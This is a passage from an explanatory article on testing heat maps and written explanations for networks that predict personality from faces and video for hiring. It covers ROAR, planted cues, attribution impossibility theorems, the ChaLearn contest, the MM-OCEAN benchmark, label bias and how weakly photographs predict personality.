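The reason seems to be the shape of the deleted area. On photographs of birds, deleting half the pixels at random left a retrained network with 71 per cent accuracy, while deleting one random rectangle of the same total size left it with 28 per cent. Scattered holes are easy to fill in from their surroundings. Class activation maps are smooth and blocky, so the test probably favours them over pixel-by-pixel gradients.

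Song and colleagues also prove that a map can score higher than another while containing no information about the model. In their example, a picture has two pixels and the label depends only on the first. One map marks whichever pixel the model is supposed to rely on, while another always marks the first. Deleting the first pixel always removes the information that determines the label, so the second map scores higher without describing any model. Similarly, a fixed patch over the mouth could score higher than an accurate map of a personality network that relies on hair.

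They presented this work at a workshop in 2026, and they don't advise giving up ROAR, only reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the scores. ROAR also doesn't address what an applicant wants to know about a trait score, which is what raised or lowered it. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies ROAR to models that output numbers, and notes that it concerns which inputs matter for a model's overall accuracy, not for any one prediction. ROAR should also be unaffected by the signs of the attributions.

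### Planting a false cue

Another approach is to build a network whose reasons we know. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children before puberty, so that a network could learn "tag means young child" instead of judging the bones. They also used a striped pattern and a blurred background as cues.

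They then tested whether the network relied on the cue by adding it to pictures the network had put in another class and counting how often the prediction switched to the class associated with the cue. They treated the network as relying on the cue if more than 85 per cent of the predictions switched. For a normal network, the rate had to stay below 10 per cent.

The maps marked the tag when the picture contained one and the network relied on it. But they also tended to mark it for normal networks that ignored it. On the hand X-rays, the similarity between a gradient map and a map of the tag alone was 0.65 for the tag-dependent network and 0.56 for the normal one, on a scale where identical pictures score 1. A red patch could likewise appear over an applicant's glasses even if the network ignored them. None of the four heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no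 obvious shape to highlight.

The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings for the faulty network:

| Explanation shown | Not warned about false cues | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
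| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more cautious, but people rejected the network only if they had been warned and could look up the cue by name. Among those who were not warned, no median rating fell below the middle of the scale.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a measure that works across all types of explanation. Both this claim and the user study's finding could be true, since a map can contain information that a person doesn't notice. Planting cues is still the most direct of these tests because the researcher knows the right answer, as in Huynh and colleagues' experiments on pain. However, a network may handle an artificial tag differently from the cues it learns by itself.

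### What attribution methods cannot guarantee

Explanation methods still need testing even when they have appealing mathematical properties. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) shows that two of the most popular properties guarantee much less than people assume.

A method is *complete* if its attributions φ add up to the difference between this output and the average output over some set of reference inputs *X*:

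$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is *linear* if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, have both properties.

Here are two invented networks that score people only by the brightness of the picture. The reference is a black picture, and the applicant's picture has a brightness of 0.8:

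| Brightness | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 (applicant) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 for both networks. The applicant would reasonably conclude that a brighter lamp will raise the score, but it does so only with network A and lowers the score with network B.

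The theorem generalises this trick. It assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value, and that the reference inputs include values outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the type of model is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and bend freely elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks are. Then for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both. A person who sees only the attribution can't tell a model that rises here from one that falls, or from one that ignores the feature. In terms of error rates, for any rule based on the attribution,

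$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the worst-case chance of reporting no effect when there is none. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and no rule can guarantee a better combination.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on trained networks than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each method to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels,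 which is a harsh test because hardly anyone wants to know the effect of one pixel.

The theorem doesn't directly cover most of the personality maps. Grad-CAM isn't complete, because it sets negative values to zero. A plain CAM is complete, but the calculation it describes, from feature maps to the total before squashing, is linear, and attributions are reliable for linear models. Its weakness is that it doesn't describe the many layers between the pixels and the feature maps. The theorem does cover Shapley values for parts of the face.

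The way out is to ask one specific question and put it to the network itself. To find out whether a brighter lamp would help, run the network on a brighter picture. The theorem limits people who see only the attribution, and this person sees the network's output in exactly the range that matters. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs are enough. Try *n* random values of a feature within a distance *δ*, and report an effect if any of them changes the output by more than *ε*. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the input, this never gives a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability

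$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five runs give 92 per cent. The estimated number of runs rises steeply when features have to change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. This is a good reason to test a few meaningful edits, such as a smile or a pair of glasses, instead of thousands of pixels.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes that several equally good models use the features differently. Such correlations are common in faces, for example between raised lip corners and raised cheeks.

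### The best map depends on the score

Researchers who propose a new kind of heat map usually show that it beats older ones on some numerical score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* compares CAM variants on 12 networks and 50,000 photographs of objects, using six scores. These are some of its results for VGG-16, a classic convolutional network:

| Score | RandomCAM | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGradCAM |
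|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence lost when only the marked area is kept (lower is better) | 72.4 | 22.7 | 22.4 | **20.4** |
| Similarity to a new map of the marked area (higher) | 60.9 | 89.6 | **96.2** | 90.8 |
| Amount of the picture marked (lower) | **16.8** | 30.1 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| Combination of the three above (higher) | 46.4 | 78.1 | **79.0** | 78.8 |
| Pictures where confidence rises when only the marked area is kept (higher) | 4.6 | 30.0 | 26.7 | **32.5** |
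| Confidence lost when the marked area is hidden (higher) | 15.1 | 38.7 | 38.0 | **40.2** |

RandomCAM is a control that gives every feature map a random weight, yet it does best on the third score. Either Grad-CAM++ or XGradCAM does best on each of the others. Fake-CAM, an even less informative method, marks every pixel equally except one, yet gets nearly perfect results on three of the six scores.

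The scores also depend on the layer used to draw the map. On ResNet-18, XGradCAM and Grad-CAM are identical just before the pooling step, with a combined score of 77.1. If you draw the map earlier, before a normalisation step and a zeroing of negative values, Grad-CAM still scores 76.9, but XGradCAM drops to 62.4. For four transformer networks, moving to an earlier layer left most methods no better than RandomCAM on three of the scores.

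None of these scores can be applied to personality prediction unchanged. They count an area as important if covering it lowers the network's confidence, but covering a frown should raise an extraversion score. A personality study would have to compare the sign and size of each change with what the map predicted.

### A test plan for a trait network

A convincing evaluation of heat maps for a network like the 2016 winner could run as follows.

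**Separate the speakers.** Put all clips from one YouTube channel in the same set. Otherwise the maps may show what the network memorised.

One can compare a heat map with two control maps that ignore the network, a blurred spot in the middle of every frame and a filled-in box from a face detector. One covers the tenth of the picture with the highest heat map values, then the same area according to each control, using several kinds of filler. If covering the heat map's area doesn't change the score more than covering part of the face box does, the heat map adds nothing to the explanation that the network uses the face.

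One can test a heat map by replacing the network's weights with random numbers, starting with only the final weights, which differ between traits. If the map hardly changes, it shows where the feature maps are active, which is probably the face, and nothing specific to the trait. One can then continue down through the layers, comparing signed maps at each step.

One can test an explanation by planting a cue of known size. From the speakers who don't wear glasses, one picks half at random, draws glasses on their faces in all their clips, and raises their conscientiousness labels by 0.1, leaving the other four labels unchanged. Anyone whose label would exceed 1 is left out. Because the choice is random, the glasses are not systematically linked to age, lighting or anything else about the speakers.

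After training, we can score new faces with and without glasses. If glasses raise conscientiousness by about 0.1 and the other traits don't move, the glasses should count only towards conscientiousness in a correct explanation. We can also train a second network on the same pictures with the original labels. A map that marks the glasses in both networks is a false alarm. It would also be worth repeating this with a slight colour tint instead of glasses, because maps do worst on cues without a location. Finally, we can show the maps to people who don't know about the cue, and only the scores to a control group.

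One test is to compare the heat maps of neighbouring frames. At 25 frames per second, two successive frames are almost identical. If the score stays the same but the red patch jumps from the mouth to the forehead, the map isn't much use. But the blurred spot is perfectly stable, so stability alone doesn't show that a map describes the network.

Results should be reported separately for each trait. One can use the extraversion map to predict how covering each region changes the extraversion score, then check whether the agreeableness map predicts those changes equally well. If it does, the maps aren't specific to the trait.

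The personality studies discussed so far cover only parts of this plan:

| Test | Closest personality study |
|---|---|
| No shared speakers | Gürpınar and colleagues separated people, and Ras and colleagues separated videos, but both were comparing accuracy, not testing maps |
| Control maps | Ventura and colleagues measured overlap with a face box, without a centred spot for comparison |
| Weight randomisation | None |
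| Planted cue | None in training; Bayerischer Rundfunk added glasses and bookshelves when testing a finished product |
| Neighbouring frames | None |
| Separate traits | Güçlütürk and colleagues for covered regions, Ventura and colleagues for heat maps |

The "None" entries cover only the studies described here, and a less prominent study may have run one of the missing tests. Grant, Ventura and Güçlütürk and their colleagues published between 2015 and 2017, before the standard versions of weight randomisation and remove-and-retrain appeared in 2018. Ilmini and Fernando in 2023 and Chen and colleagues in 2026 could have used these tests, but instead measured how much of the map fell on the person and how similar the maps were across personality types. A map that does not depend on the network could do well on both measures.

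## Do transparent models and written explanations do better?

Heat maps need so much testing because they are produced after the model makes its prediction and may not match the calculation they are meant to explain. As alternatives, researchers have tried building the model from steps a person can follow or having a system give its reasons in words.

### The 2017 job-screening challenge

ChaLearn's 2017 contest on the First Impressions dataset required explanations as well as scores. In the first stage, teams predicted the interview label, which comes from the workers' choices of whom to invite. In the second, they had to explain each prediction in text and could add pictures. The organisers called the contest a "coopetition" because it also rewarded teams for sharing code.

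Escalante and colleagues report that 72 teams registered, but only two completed the second stage. One was the team of Kaya, Gürpınar and Salah, and the other was Wicaksana and Liem. A jury with experts in psychology, recruitment, machine learning and computer vision rated the explanations for a small selection of clips on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Criterion | Kaya and colleagues | Wicaksana and Liem |
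|---|---|---|
| Clarity: is the text understandable? | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Explainability: does it give relevant reasons for the decision? | 3.58 | 3.23 |
| Soundness: are the reasons rational and in line with psychology? | 3.40 | 3.43 |
| Interpretability: does it help people understand the model? | 3.83 | 2.40 |
| Creativity | 2.67 | 3.40 |
| Average | 3.56 | 3.16 |

The organisers declared a tie. *Layered Regression Analysis on Multimodal Approach for Personality and Job Candidacy Prediction* (Wicaksana, 2017) reports that the differences were not statistically significant.

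None of the five criteria required anyone to change a video and check whether the system responded as its explanation implied. The interpretability criterion comes closest, but an explanation can give people a clear but wrong picture of the model. A simple control would have been to give the jury some explanations generated for other clips. If those had scored just as well, the jury would mostly have been rating the writing.

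### A decision tree on top of opaque features

Kaya and colleagues won the first stage with an accuracy of 0.921 on the interview label, where a constant guess gets 0.882. Their system works like this:

1. As in the fusion study by Gürpınar and colleagues, one network processes the face and another the whole first frame. Each calculates 4,096 features per image.
2. Texture filters add another 50,112 features of the face per clip, and a program measures the pitch, energy and other properties of the sound.
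3. One model predicts the labels from the face, and another predicts them from the sound and the scene.
4. A random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees, combines these predictions into five trait scores and an interview score.
5. A program marks each trait score as "high" or "low", depending on whether it is above the training average.
6. A single decision tree checks these marks one after another and ends in "invite" or "do not invite".
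7. Another program turns the path through the tree into sentences.

Only the last three steps are transparent. In one published example, the stated reason for the system rejecting a woman is her low apparent agreeableness and extraversion. A reader can follow that step but can't tell why the system rated her agreeableness as low. The text attributes this impression to "facial features" without naming any. It also suggests that her combination of traits "does not leave a genuine impression", an interpretation that is not in the tree.

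The high and low marks are often wrong. When the researchers adapted their system to predict "high" or "low" directly, it was right 75.6 per cent of the time, averaged over the five traits on the test clips. If errors on different traits were independent, it would get all five marks right for only one person in four. They probably tend to occur together, so the true share should be higher. But the tree checks agreeableness first, and that was the hardest trait to classify.

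Wicaksana objects to the cut-off itself. Someone just above the average gets the same "high" label as the top scorer, and a tiny difference in one score can reverse the decision.

The interview score that won the first stage came from the random forest. The tree learned separately to predict the interview label from the trait marks, so if the two disagree about an applicant, the text explains the tree's decision. Escalante and colleagues report the tree's accuracy as 94.2 per cent but don't say which clips they measured it on. The adapted system reached only 77.1 per cent on the test clips, so the higher figure probably comes from clips used in training.

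### Linear models with features that have names

Wicaksana and Liem chose their features so that a program could describe each one in plain language. They used 65 in total:

- 52 measurements of action units, such as how often the lip corners rose and how strongly
- three measures of how much the face moved
- eight readability formulas applied to the transcript
- the number of words and the number of different words

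They fitted a separate model to each of these four groups and averaged the four predictions. Within a group, principal component analysis first combines correlated features into a smaller number of components, and a linear regression then gives each component a coefficient *β*. If *W* is the share of feature *j* in component *m*, the total weight of the feature in its group's prediction is

$$w_j = \sum_m W_{jm}\,\beta_m$$

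The whole model is therefore a weighted sum, so anyone with the weights can calculate exactly how much each feature added to a score, compared with an average person. This is an advantage over a heat map.

However, the written reports don't list these total weights. For each group, the program picks the two components with the largest coefficients and comments on the features that contribute most to them. These comments can mislead if the program takes a feature's sign from a single component. Suppose smile strength has a share of 0.8 in a component with coefficient 1 and −0.6 in a component with coefficient 2. Based on the first component alone, smiling appears to raise the score, but its total weight is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

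The features still come from opaque software. OpenFace estimates the action units, and its errors carry over into the explanation. Wicaksana's thesis includes a full report on one person, for whom OpenFace detected tightened lips (AU23) in every frame. That put the person at the 100th percentile for how often the lips tightened, but at percentile 0 for how strongly they did so on average. The same report puts the person at percentile 0 for average facial movement, yet includes the comment "this person moves a lot".

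The readability formulas have a different problem. Most were designed for longer written texts, but this person spoke only 31 words. One formula put the language at second-grade level, two at fourth-grade and another at seventh-grade. In the report, the word counts follow a remark that cognitive ability may matter for the job, but nobody had tested whether the counts measure it.

The simplicity also reduces accuracy. The linear model scored 0.888 on the interview label, which is only 5 per cent less error than a constant guess, compared with 33 per cent less for Kaya and colleagues' model. Wicaksana later added features for sound and emotional expressions and used a second regression to weight the groups of features. This raised the accuracy to 0.895, or 11 per cent less error than a constant guess. An employer couldn't solve this problem by scoring people with the more accurate model and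 explaining the scores with the linear one, because the explanation would describe a model that hadn't made the decision.

Escalante and colleagues suggest that the ideal may be a mixed system, with opaque early stages and a transparent final decision. This would help applicants dispute the final rule, such as one that rejects people with low agreeableness, but not their own agreeableness rating, which would come from the opaque stages.

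### What the interview label measures

The final rule is easy to reconstruct from the trait labels. Güçlütürk and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the crowd's labels and found that the five traits accounted for about 91 per cent of the variation in the interview label (*R*² = 0.906). Conscientiousness had the largest coefficient, above 0.33, and extraversion the smallest, below 0.09. They explained individual decisions by naming the two traits that contributed most.

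This regression reflects how the annotators answered. For each pair of clips, they answered all six questions on the same screen. A worker who liked the person on the left could choose "left" six times, and this alone would make the labels agree. All six scores would also rise together if a clip happened to go to unusually generous workers. Asking one group of workers about traits and another about interviews would show how much of the 91 per cent remains without these effects.

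It is also not evidence about job performance. The workers had no job description, the people in the clips were vloggers who hadn't applied for anything, and nobody recorded how well they worked. The coefficient for conscientiousness shows only that workers preferred to invite people who looked organised.

Even as a description of habits, the result depends on the method. The regression ranks conscientiousness first, but Kaya and colleagues' decision tree starts with agreeableness. One reason may be that the tree uses predicted traits instead of the crowd's labels. Another is that a regression coefficient shows what a trait adds when the other four stay fixed, while a tree starts with the trait that is most informative by itself.

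Suppose the interview score is 0.4 times conscientiousness plus 0.35 times agreeableness plus 0.25 times emotional stability, and all three traits have the same variance. If agreeableness and stability correlate at 0.8 and the other pairs at 0.3, agreeableness is the best single predictor of the score, even though conscientiousness has the largest weight. An applicant who asks which trait mattered most could correctly be told either one.

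### Language models that rate people and give reasons

Multimodal language models can skip the named features and simply write an explanation. MM-OCEAN, the benchmark that *Perception or Prejudice* introduced in May 2026, tests whether they can also find the behaviour that supports a rating. It has 5,320 multiple-choice questions about 1,104 clips, which its developers produced in several steps:

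1. A language model lists small events in the clip, such as a raised eyebrow or a pause. Trained annotators then check them. They accepted 78 per cent of the events and corrected or deleted most of the rest.
2. A second model receives these events together with the person's trait levels, and writes reasons for each level.
3. A third model writes questions with six possible answers, for example about when an expression changed or which trait a gesture supports.
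4. A fourth model checks the questions. The developers remove those that two language models can answer without the video, and experts review the rest.

The developers gave 27 models three tasks: rating each trait on five levels, explaining the ratings and answering the questions about cues. GPT-4o-mini graded the explanations from 1 to 10. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Exact ratings | Cue questions correct | Correctly rated clips without the cues | All three tasks passed |
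|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.1 | 66.5 | 17.2 | 33.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.0 | 66.4 | 15.5 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.3 | 70.6 | 10.8 | 27.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 40.7 | 16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1 | 48.1 | 41.5 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 53.3 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 4.5 |

The last two columns count clips. A clip counts as correctly rated if the model gets at least three of the five traits exactly right, and its cues count as found if the model answers at least half of the clip's questions correctly. To pass all three tasks, the model must also write an explanation graded 7 or higher.

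On average, the models lacked the cues for 51 per cent of the clips they rated correctly. The three best closed models, the first three in the table, averaged about 15 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash passed all three tasks on a third of the clips, more than any other model. The average across models was 10.4 per cent.

These figures describe the models of spring 2026, and models were quickly getting better at finding cues. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the share of cue questions answered correctly more than doubled, while the share of exact ratings rose by less than three percentage points.

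### What the cue questions measure

The benchmark's baseline is random guessing, at 20 per cent, which makes correct ratings look more impressive than they are. Because 47.5 per cent of the labels are "medium", a program that always answered "medium" would beat eight of the 27 models.

Neuroticism was the hardest trait to rate, with 37.7 per cent exact ratings on average, compared with 49 to 55 per cent for the other traits. The developers suggest that models have trouble inferring emotional states from short clips. But the original labels for this trait are reversed, and the paper doesn't mention whether anyone switched them back. If nobody did, a model that correctly rated a relaxed person as low in neuroticism would have lost points.

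The headline figure of 51 per cent may also have little to do with how the models rate people. Suppose GPT-4o has a 31.9 per cent chance of answering any cue question correctly, whether or not it rated the person correctly. It would then miss the cues for 62 per cent of clips with four questions and 81 per cent of clips with five. The average clip has 4.8 questions, and the reported rate is 69.7 per cent. For Gemini 3 Flash, the same calculation gives 11 and 21 per cent, and the reported rate is 17.2 per cent.

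So the rates are about what we would expect if finding cues and rating people were unrelated. To learn more, we could compare how often a model misses the cues in clips it rates correctly and in clips it rates wrongly.

A model can also use a cue and still fail the question about it. Some questions ask what is happening inside a small box given as coordinates, or in which interval of about a second an expression changed. The models did worst on these, correctly answering 31 per cent of the questions about locations and 35 per cent of those about brief expressions. A person who finds someone friendly because of a smile might not be able to give its coordinates. The models also received only a sample of frames, which may have missed the briefest expressions. The developers acknowledge that a high rate may partly reflect the choice of questions. A model can also answer every question about a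 smile correctly and still base its rating on something else, such as a bookshelf.

The reference answers have a deeper problem, because the model that wrote the reasons was given the trait levels and had to justify them. In one clip, a man looks down and to the left while he talks. The benchmark treats this as a sign of low extraversion, so GPT-4o lost the point for answering that he was thinking carefully and was therefore high in conscientiousness. Both interpretations are plausible, but the 2016 crowd workers never gave reasons, so nobody knows whether his gaze affected their choices.

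The grading of the explanations has a similar weakness. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, was given the correct trait levels and the list of events, but not the video. Its scores were 2.1 to 3.4 points lower when the model's rating was wrong, which the developers take as a sign that it grades correctness and not style. But a grader given the correct levels can lower the score for a wrong rating without judging whether the reasons are true.

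### Testing a written reason

A fluent written explanation needs the same causal tests as a heat map. Suppose a model rates an applicant's extraversion as high and outputs the explanation that the applicant smiles and speaks with energy. A researcher can edit the smile out of the video and run the model again. If the rating stays the same, the smile may not have mattered, or the voice may have been enough without it. The researcher should therefore also test the model with the voice flattened, alone and together with the smile edit.

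It is just as important to change things the explanation leaves out, such as the room, the lighting or the applicant's apparent age. If a darker room lowers the rating but the explanation still mentions only smiles and energy, it has omitted a cause. Readers can't detect the omission from the text alone, because everything in it may be true.

The order of the output also matters. A language model writes its text in sequence, so reasons that come after a rating can't have influenced it. Asking for the reasons first lets them affect the rating but doesn't guarantee that they do. One can check by replacing the reasons with those for another applicant and letting the model continue from there. If the rating stays the same, the reasons didn't affect it.

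Another test is to tell the model that the applicant's extraversion is low and ask it to explain why. If it writes an equally convincing explanation of the same video, perhaps interpreting the smile as a sign of politeness, then the quality of the writing is not evidence for the original rating. A system that describes action units in words, like the interview system that combined them with transcripts, still needs all of these tests.

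### Which form people understand

An explanation also has to make sense to the person who receives it. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of picture for explaining a network that recognises facial expressions. The network estimates which of 12 action units are present, then predicts one of six expressions from them. Heat maps show where each action unit is in the photograph, and a program draws a 24-stroke sketch that emphasises those places.

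In interviews with 19 people, participants found heat maps without the photograph unhelpful because they couldn't see the face or its expression. The sketches sometimes drew their attention to details they had missed, such as wrinkles around the nose in a disgusted face. But some found the fainter lines distracting, or missed the direction of the gaze.

The researchers then showed the pictures to 176 people online, for 33 to 167 milliseconds in the main experiment. Participants named the expression and picked up to three action units. They did worst with heat maps alone. When the pictures stayed on screen for longer than 33 milliseconds, people identified more action units from the sketches than from any other explanation, including a photograph with the less important areas masked out. At 33 milliseconds, they recognised the expression better from a sketch than from the original photograph.

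This is good evidence that sketches communicate quickly, but it doesn't show that they describe the network. A separate image-and-text model helps shape the strokes so the sketch matches both the photograph and the predicted expression. If the network wrongly predicts "angry", the program steers the sketch towards an angry expression. Zhang and colleagues state that the method doesn't show the network's inner workings. They also asked participants which expression the sketch conveyed, not what the network would predict.

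Personality would be harder to explain with a sketch than emotion. People already know what a happy face looks like, so a few lines are enough to remind them. They have no familiar image of a conscientious face, so an applicant shown a sketch that emphasised their eyebrows would not see how eyebrows relate to being organised.

The study didn't test written explanations. Zhang and colleagues expect pictures to be more intuitive, partly because most people find terms such as "lip corner depressor" hard to understand, though they think text could complement a sketch. Wicaksana likewise expected graphs to work better than the long written reports, which might overwhelm readers. A useful test for personality scores would be to give one group of people a heat map, another a sketch and a third a short text, and ask them all to predict how the score would change if the applicant stopped smiling or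 moved to another room. Researchers could then run the network on videos edited to show these changes and count how often each group was right.

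## Can such an explanation support a decision about a real person?

Suppose a network gives a job applicant 0.35 for conscientiousness, and an explanation that passes every test attributes 0.06 of the shortfall to her dark room. The explanation is faithful to the network, but it doesn't show that she is disorganised. The network learned from the judgements of strangers who compared pairs of YouTube clips, so the explanation shows what would have made those strangers see her as less conscientious.

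Even a better heat map can't show whether the score is a valid measure of her conscientiousness. The scores from the best network Wu and colleagues tested correlated 0.73 with strangers' impressions. *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (Kachur, Osin and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which strangers' ratings correlated between −0.01 and 0.29 with people's descriptions of themselves. If the network's errors are unrelated to those self-descriptions, its scores should correlate with them at no more than about 0.73 × 0.29 = 0.21.

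### Whose impressions the labels contain

Escalante and colleagues checked whether the First Impressions labels differ between groups. The correlations look harmless. Being a woman correlates at 0.21 with the extraversion label, 0.17 with openness and 0.07 with the interview label. Being African-American correlates at −0.10 with openness and −0.07 with the interview label.

A correlation of −0.07 accounts for less than half a per cent of the variation, but it matters more once somebody draws a line. Escalante and colleagues counted a clip as "invited" if its interview label was above the overall average:

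| Group | Invited |
|---|---|
| Men | 49.5% |
| Women | 56.0% |
| Asian | 56.2% |
| White | 53.9% |
| African-American | 44.4% |

As a rule of thumb, US regulators look more closely for discrimination in hiring if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the ratio is 0.444 / 0.562 = 0.79, just under four fifths. The higher rate is for Asian people, who appear in only 3 per cent of the clips, so it is uncertain. Compared with white people, the ratio is 0.82. An employer could therefore have a legal problem even if the network reproduced these labels perfectly.

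Comparing one characteristic at a time also hides the largest gap. Pérez Principi and colleagues, in *On the Effect of Observed Subject Biases in Apparent Personality Analysis*, list average labels for each combination of ethnicity and gender. They reversed the inverted neuroticism labels, so a high N means high neuroticism.

| Group | O | C | E | A | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
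| White women | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| African-American men | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| African-American women | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The two groups of men are within 0.02 of each other on every trait. African-American women score 0.08 below white women on openness (about half a standard deviation) and 0.06 below on conscientiousness and extraversion. An auditor who compared only men with women, or only Black people with white people, would miss most of this difference.

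*Person Perception Biases Exposed* (Jacques Junior, Palmero and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the workers' original choices. When workers compared an African-American woman with a white woman, they chose the African-American woman for the interview 45.6 per cent of the time. In the same pairs, her final label was higher only 37.7 per cent of the time. In the equivalent pairs of men, the figure fell much less, from 48.8 to 47.0 per cent.

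They conclude that the conversion from choices to scores may magnify bias. This is probably because the conversion averages out the workers' disagreements and keeps what they share. Suppose every woman in one group has a hidden strength 0.2 below every woman in the other. By the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, workers would choose the woman from the stronger group only 55 per cent of the time, but her score would be higher in every pair. The conversion in this example turns a slight, inconsistent preference into a fixed ranking without adding any prejudice, and an employer would then apply that ranking to everybody.

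When comparing two white people of the same sex, workers tended to prefer the older man, except on openness and extraversion, and the younger woman on nearly everything. They also tended to prefer the more attractive person, especially when both were women. Software estimated both age and attractiveness. The age estimates were off by seven years on average in a separate test, and the attractiveness model was trained on ratings from 60 volunteers aged 18 to 27.

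Networks learn these patterns. Escalante and colleagues examined the 2017 contest winner's predictions and found that men's chances of an invitation rose with age, as in the labels. Women's chances peaked at ages 25 to 32, whereas the labels peak at 19 to 24.

None of this proves that the workers were prejudiced. The dataset isn't a random sample, and the women who post videos of themselves may really be more outgoing than the men who do. Separating the two explanations would require information about the people in the clips other than strangers' impressions of them.

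A heat map wouldn't help an applicant notice the problem either. If a network gives lower scores to African-American women, the evidence is spread over the whole face, and a map that is red all over the face looks the same for everyone.

### What a photograph reveals about the person

Some researchers have looked for signs of personality in a single measurement, the width of the face divided by its height. Earlier studies had linked wide faces to aggression and cheating, mostly in men. Kosinski (2017) points out that five of ten landmark studies had fewer than 25 participants. He measured the ratio in Facebook photographs of 137,163 people who had filled in psychological questionnaires.

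The correlations with the Big Five were between 0.01 and 0.075 in size. Even the largest accounts for about half a per cent of the variation in a trait. Ratios from two photographs of the same person correlated 0.60, and correcting for this measurement error raises the largest correlation only to about 0.10.

A network can use everything in the picture, so it may succeed where a single ratio fails. Kachur and colleagues trained theirs on self-reports rather than strangers' ratings. They recruited Russian-speaking volunteers through social media and collected 12,447 usable questionnaires and 31,367 photographs. They asked for a neutral expression and no make-up. One network condensed each face into 128 numbers, and a second predicted the five traits from those numbers, separately for men and women.

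For 1,245 people who weren't in the training data, the correlations ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness, averaging 0.24. That is clearly better than chance and about as good as strangers are at their best.

Kachur and colleagues report average errors of 0.89 to 1.04 standard deviations for the network's scores, compared with about 1.1 for random scores. Taken at face value, the network was less accurate than ignoring the photograph and predicting the average for everyone, which would give an average error of about 0.80 if scores follow a bell curve.

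This happens because they stretched the predictions until they varied as much as the questionnaire scores. Predictions from a weak model should stay close to the average. If one multiplies each standardised prediction by the correlation *r*, the typical error becomes √(1 − *r*²) standard deviations. For *r* = 0.24 that is 0.97, which is 3 per cent smaller than the error from predicting the average for everybody. A company that reports extreme personality scores from a photograph has probably skipped this multiplication.

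It also isn't clear what the network detected. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge that lighting, head angle, light make-up and other choices may have revealed people's personalities, and they describe taking a photograph of oneself as a behavioural act. Age could also explain part of their best result, because they trained separate models for men and women but not for different ages. Kosinski found that a small correlation between face width and men's conscientiousness shrank from 0.090 to 0.060 when he controlled for age.

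The predicted traits also correlate differently from the traits measured by questionnaire. People who scored higher on openness in the questionnaires tended to score slightly higher on agreeableness (a correlation of about 0.2), but those with higher predicted openness tended to have lower predicted agreeableness (−0.32 for men and −0.24 for women).

### What the correlation means for one applicant

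If a model with a correlation of 0.24 predicts that a woman's conscientiousness is one standard deviation above average, the best guess is that she is at the 60th percentile. There is a 95 per cent chance that she is between the 5th and 98th percentiles, and a 40 per cent chance that she is below average.

If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the chance that the model puts two random people in the right order is

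$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

The same formula shows what happens if an employer rejects everyone in the bottom half of the predicted scores. Among 1,000 applicants, 500 really are above average on the trait:

| Correlation | Example | Pairs in the right order | Above-average people rejected (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tossing a coin | 50% | 250 |
| 0.14 | Women's openness from photographs | 54% | 228 |
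| 0.24 | Average for Kachur and colleagues | 58% | 211 |
| 0.36 | Men's conscientiousness from photographs | 62% | 191 |
| 0.73 | Strangers' impressions from video | 76% | 120 |

The last row shows how well a current network predicts what strangers think of someone's personality. An employer who quotes that figure as the accuracy of a personality test is misreading it, because it doesn't measure how well the network predicts the person's actual personality.

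Using the average photograph model, the employer rejects 211 good applicants, 39 fewer than by tossing a coin. Each of them could receive a perfectly faithful explanation of her score.

### Photographs and careers

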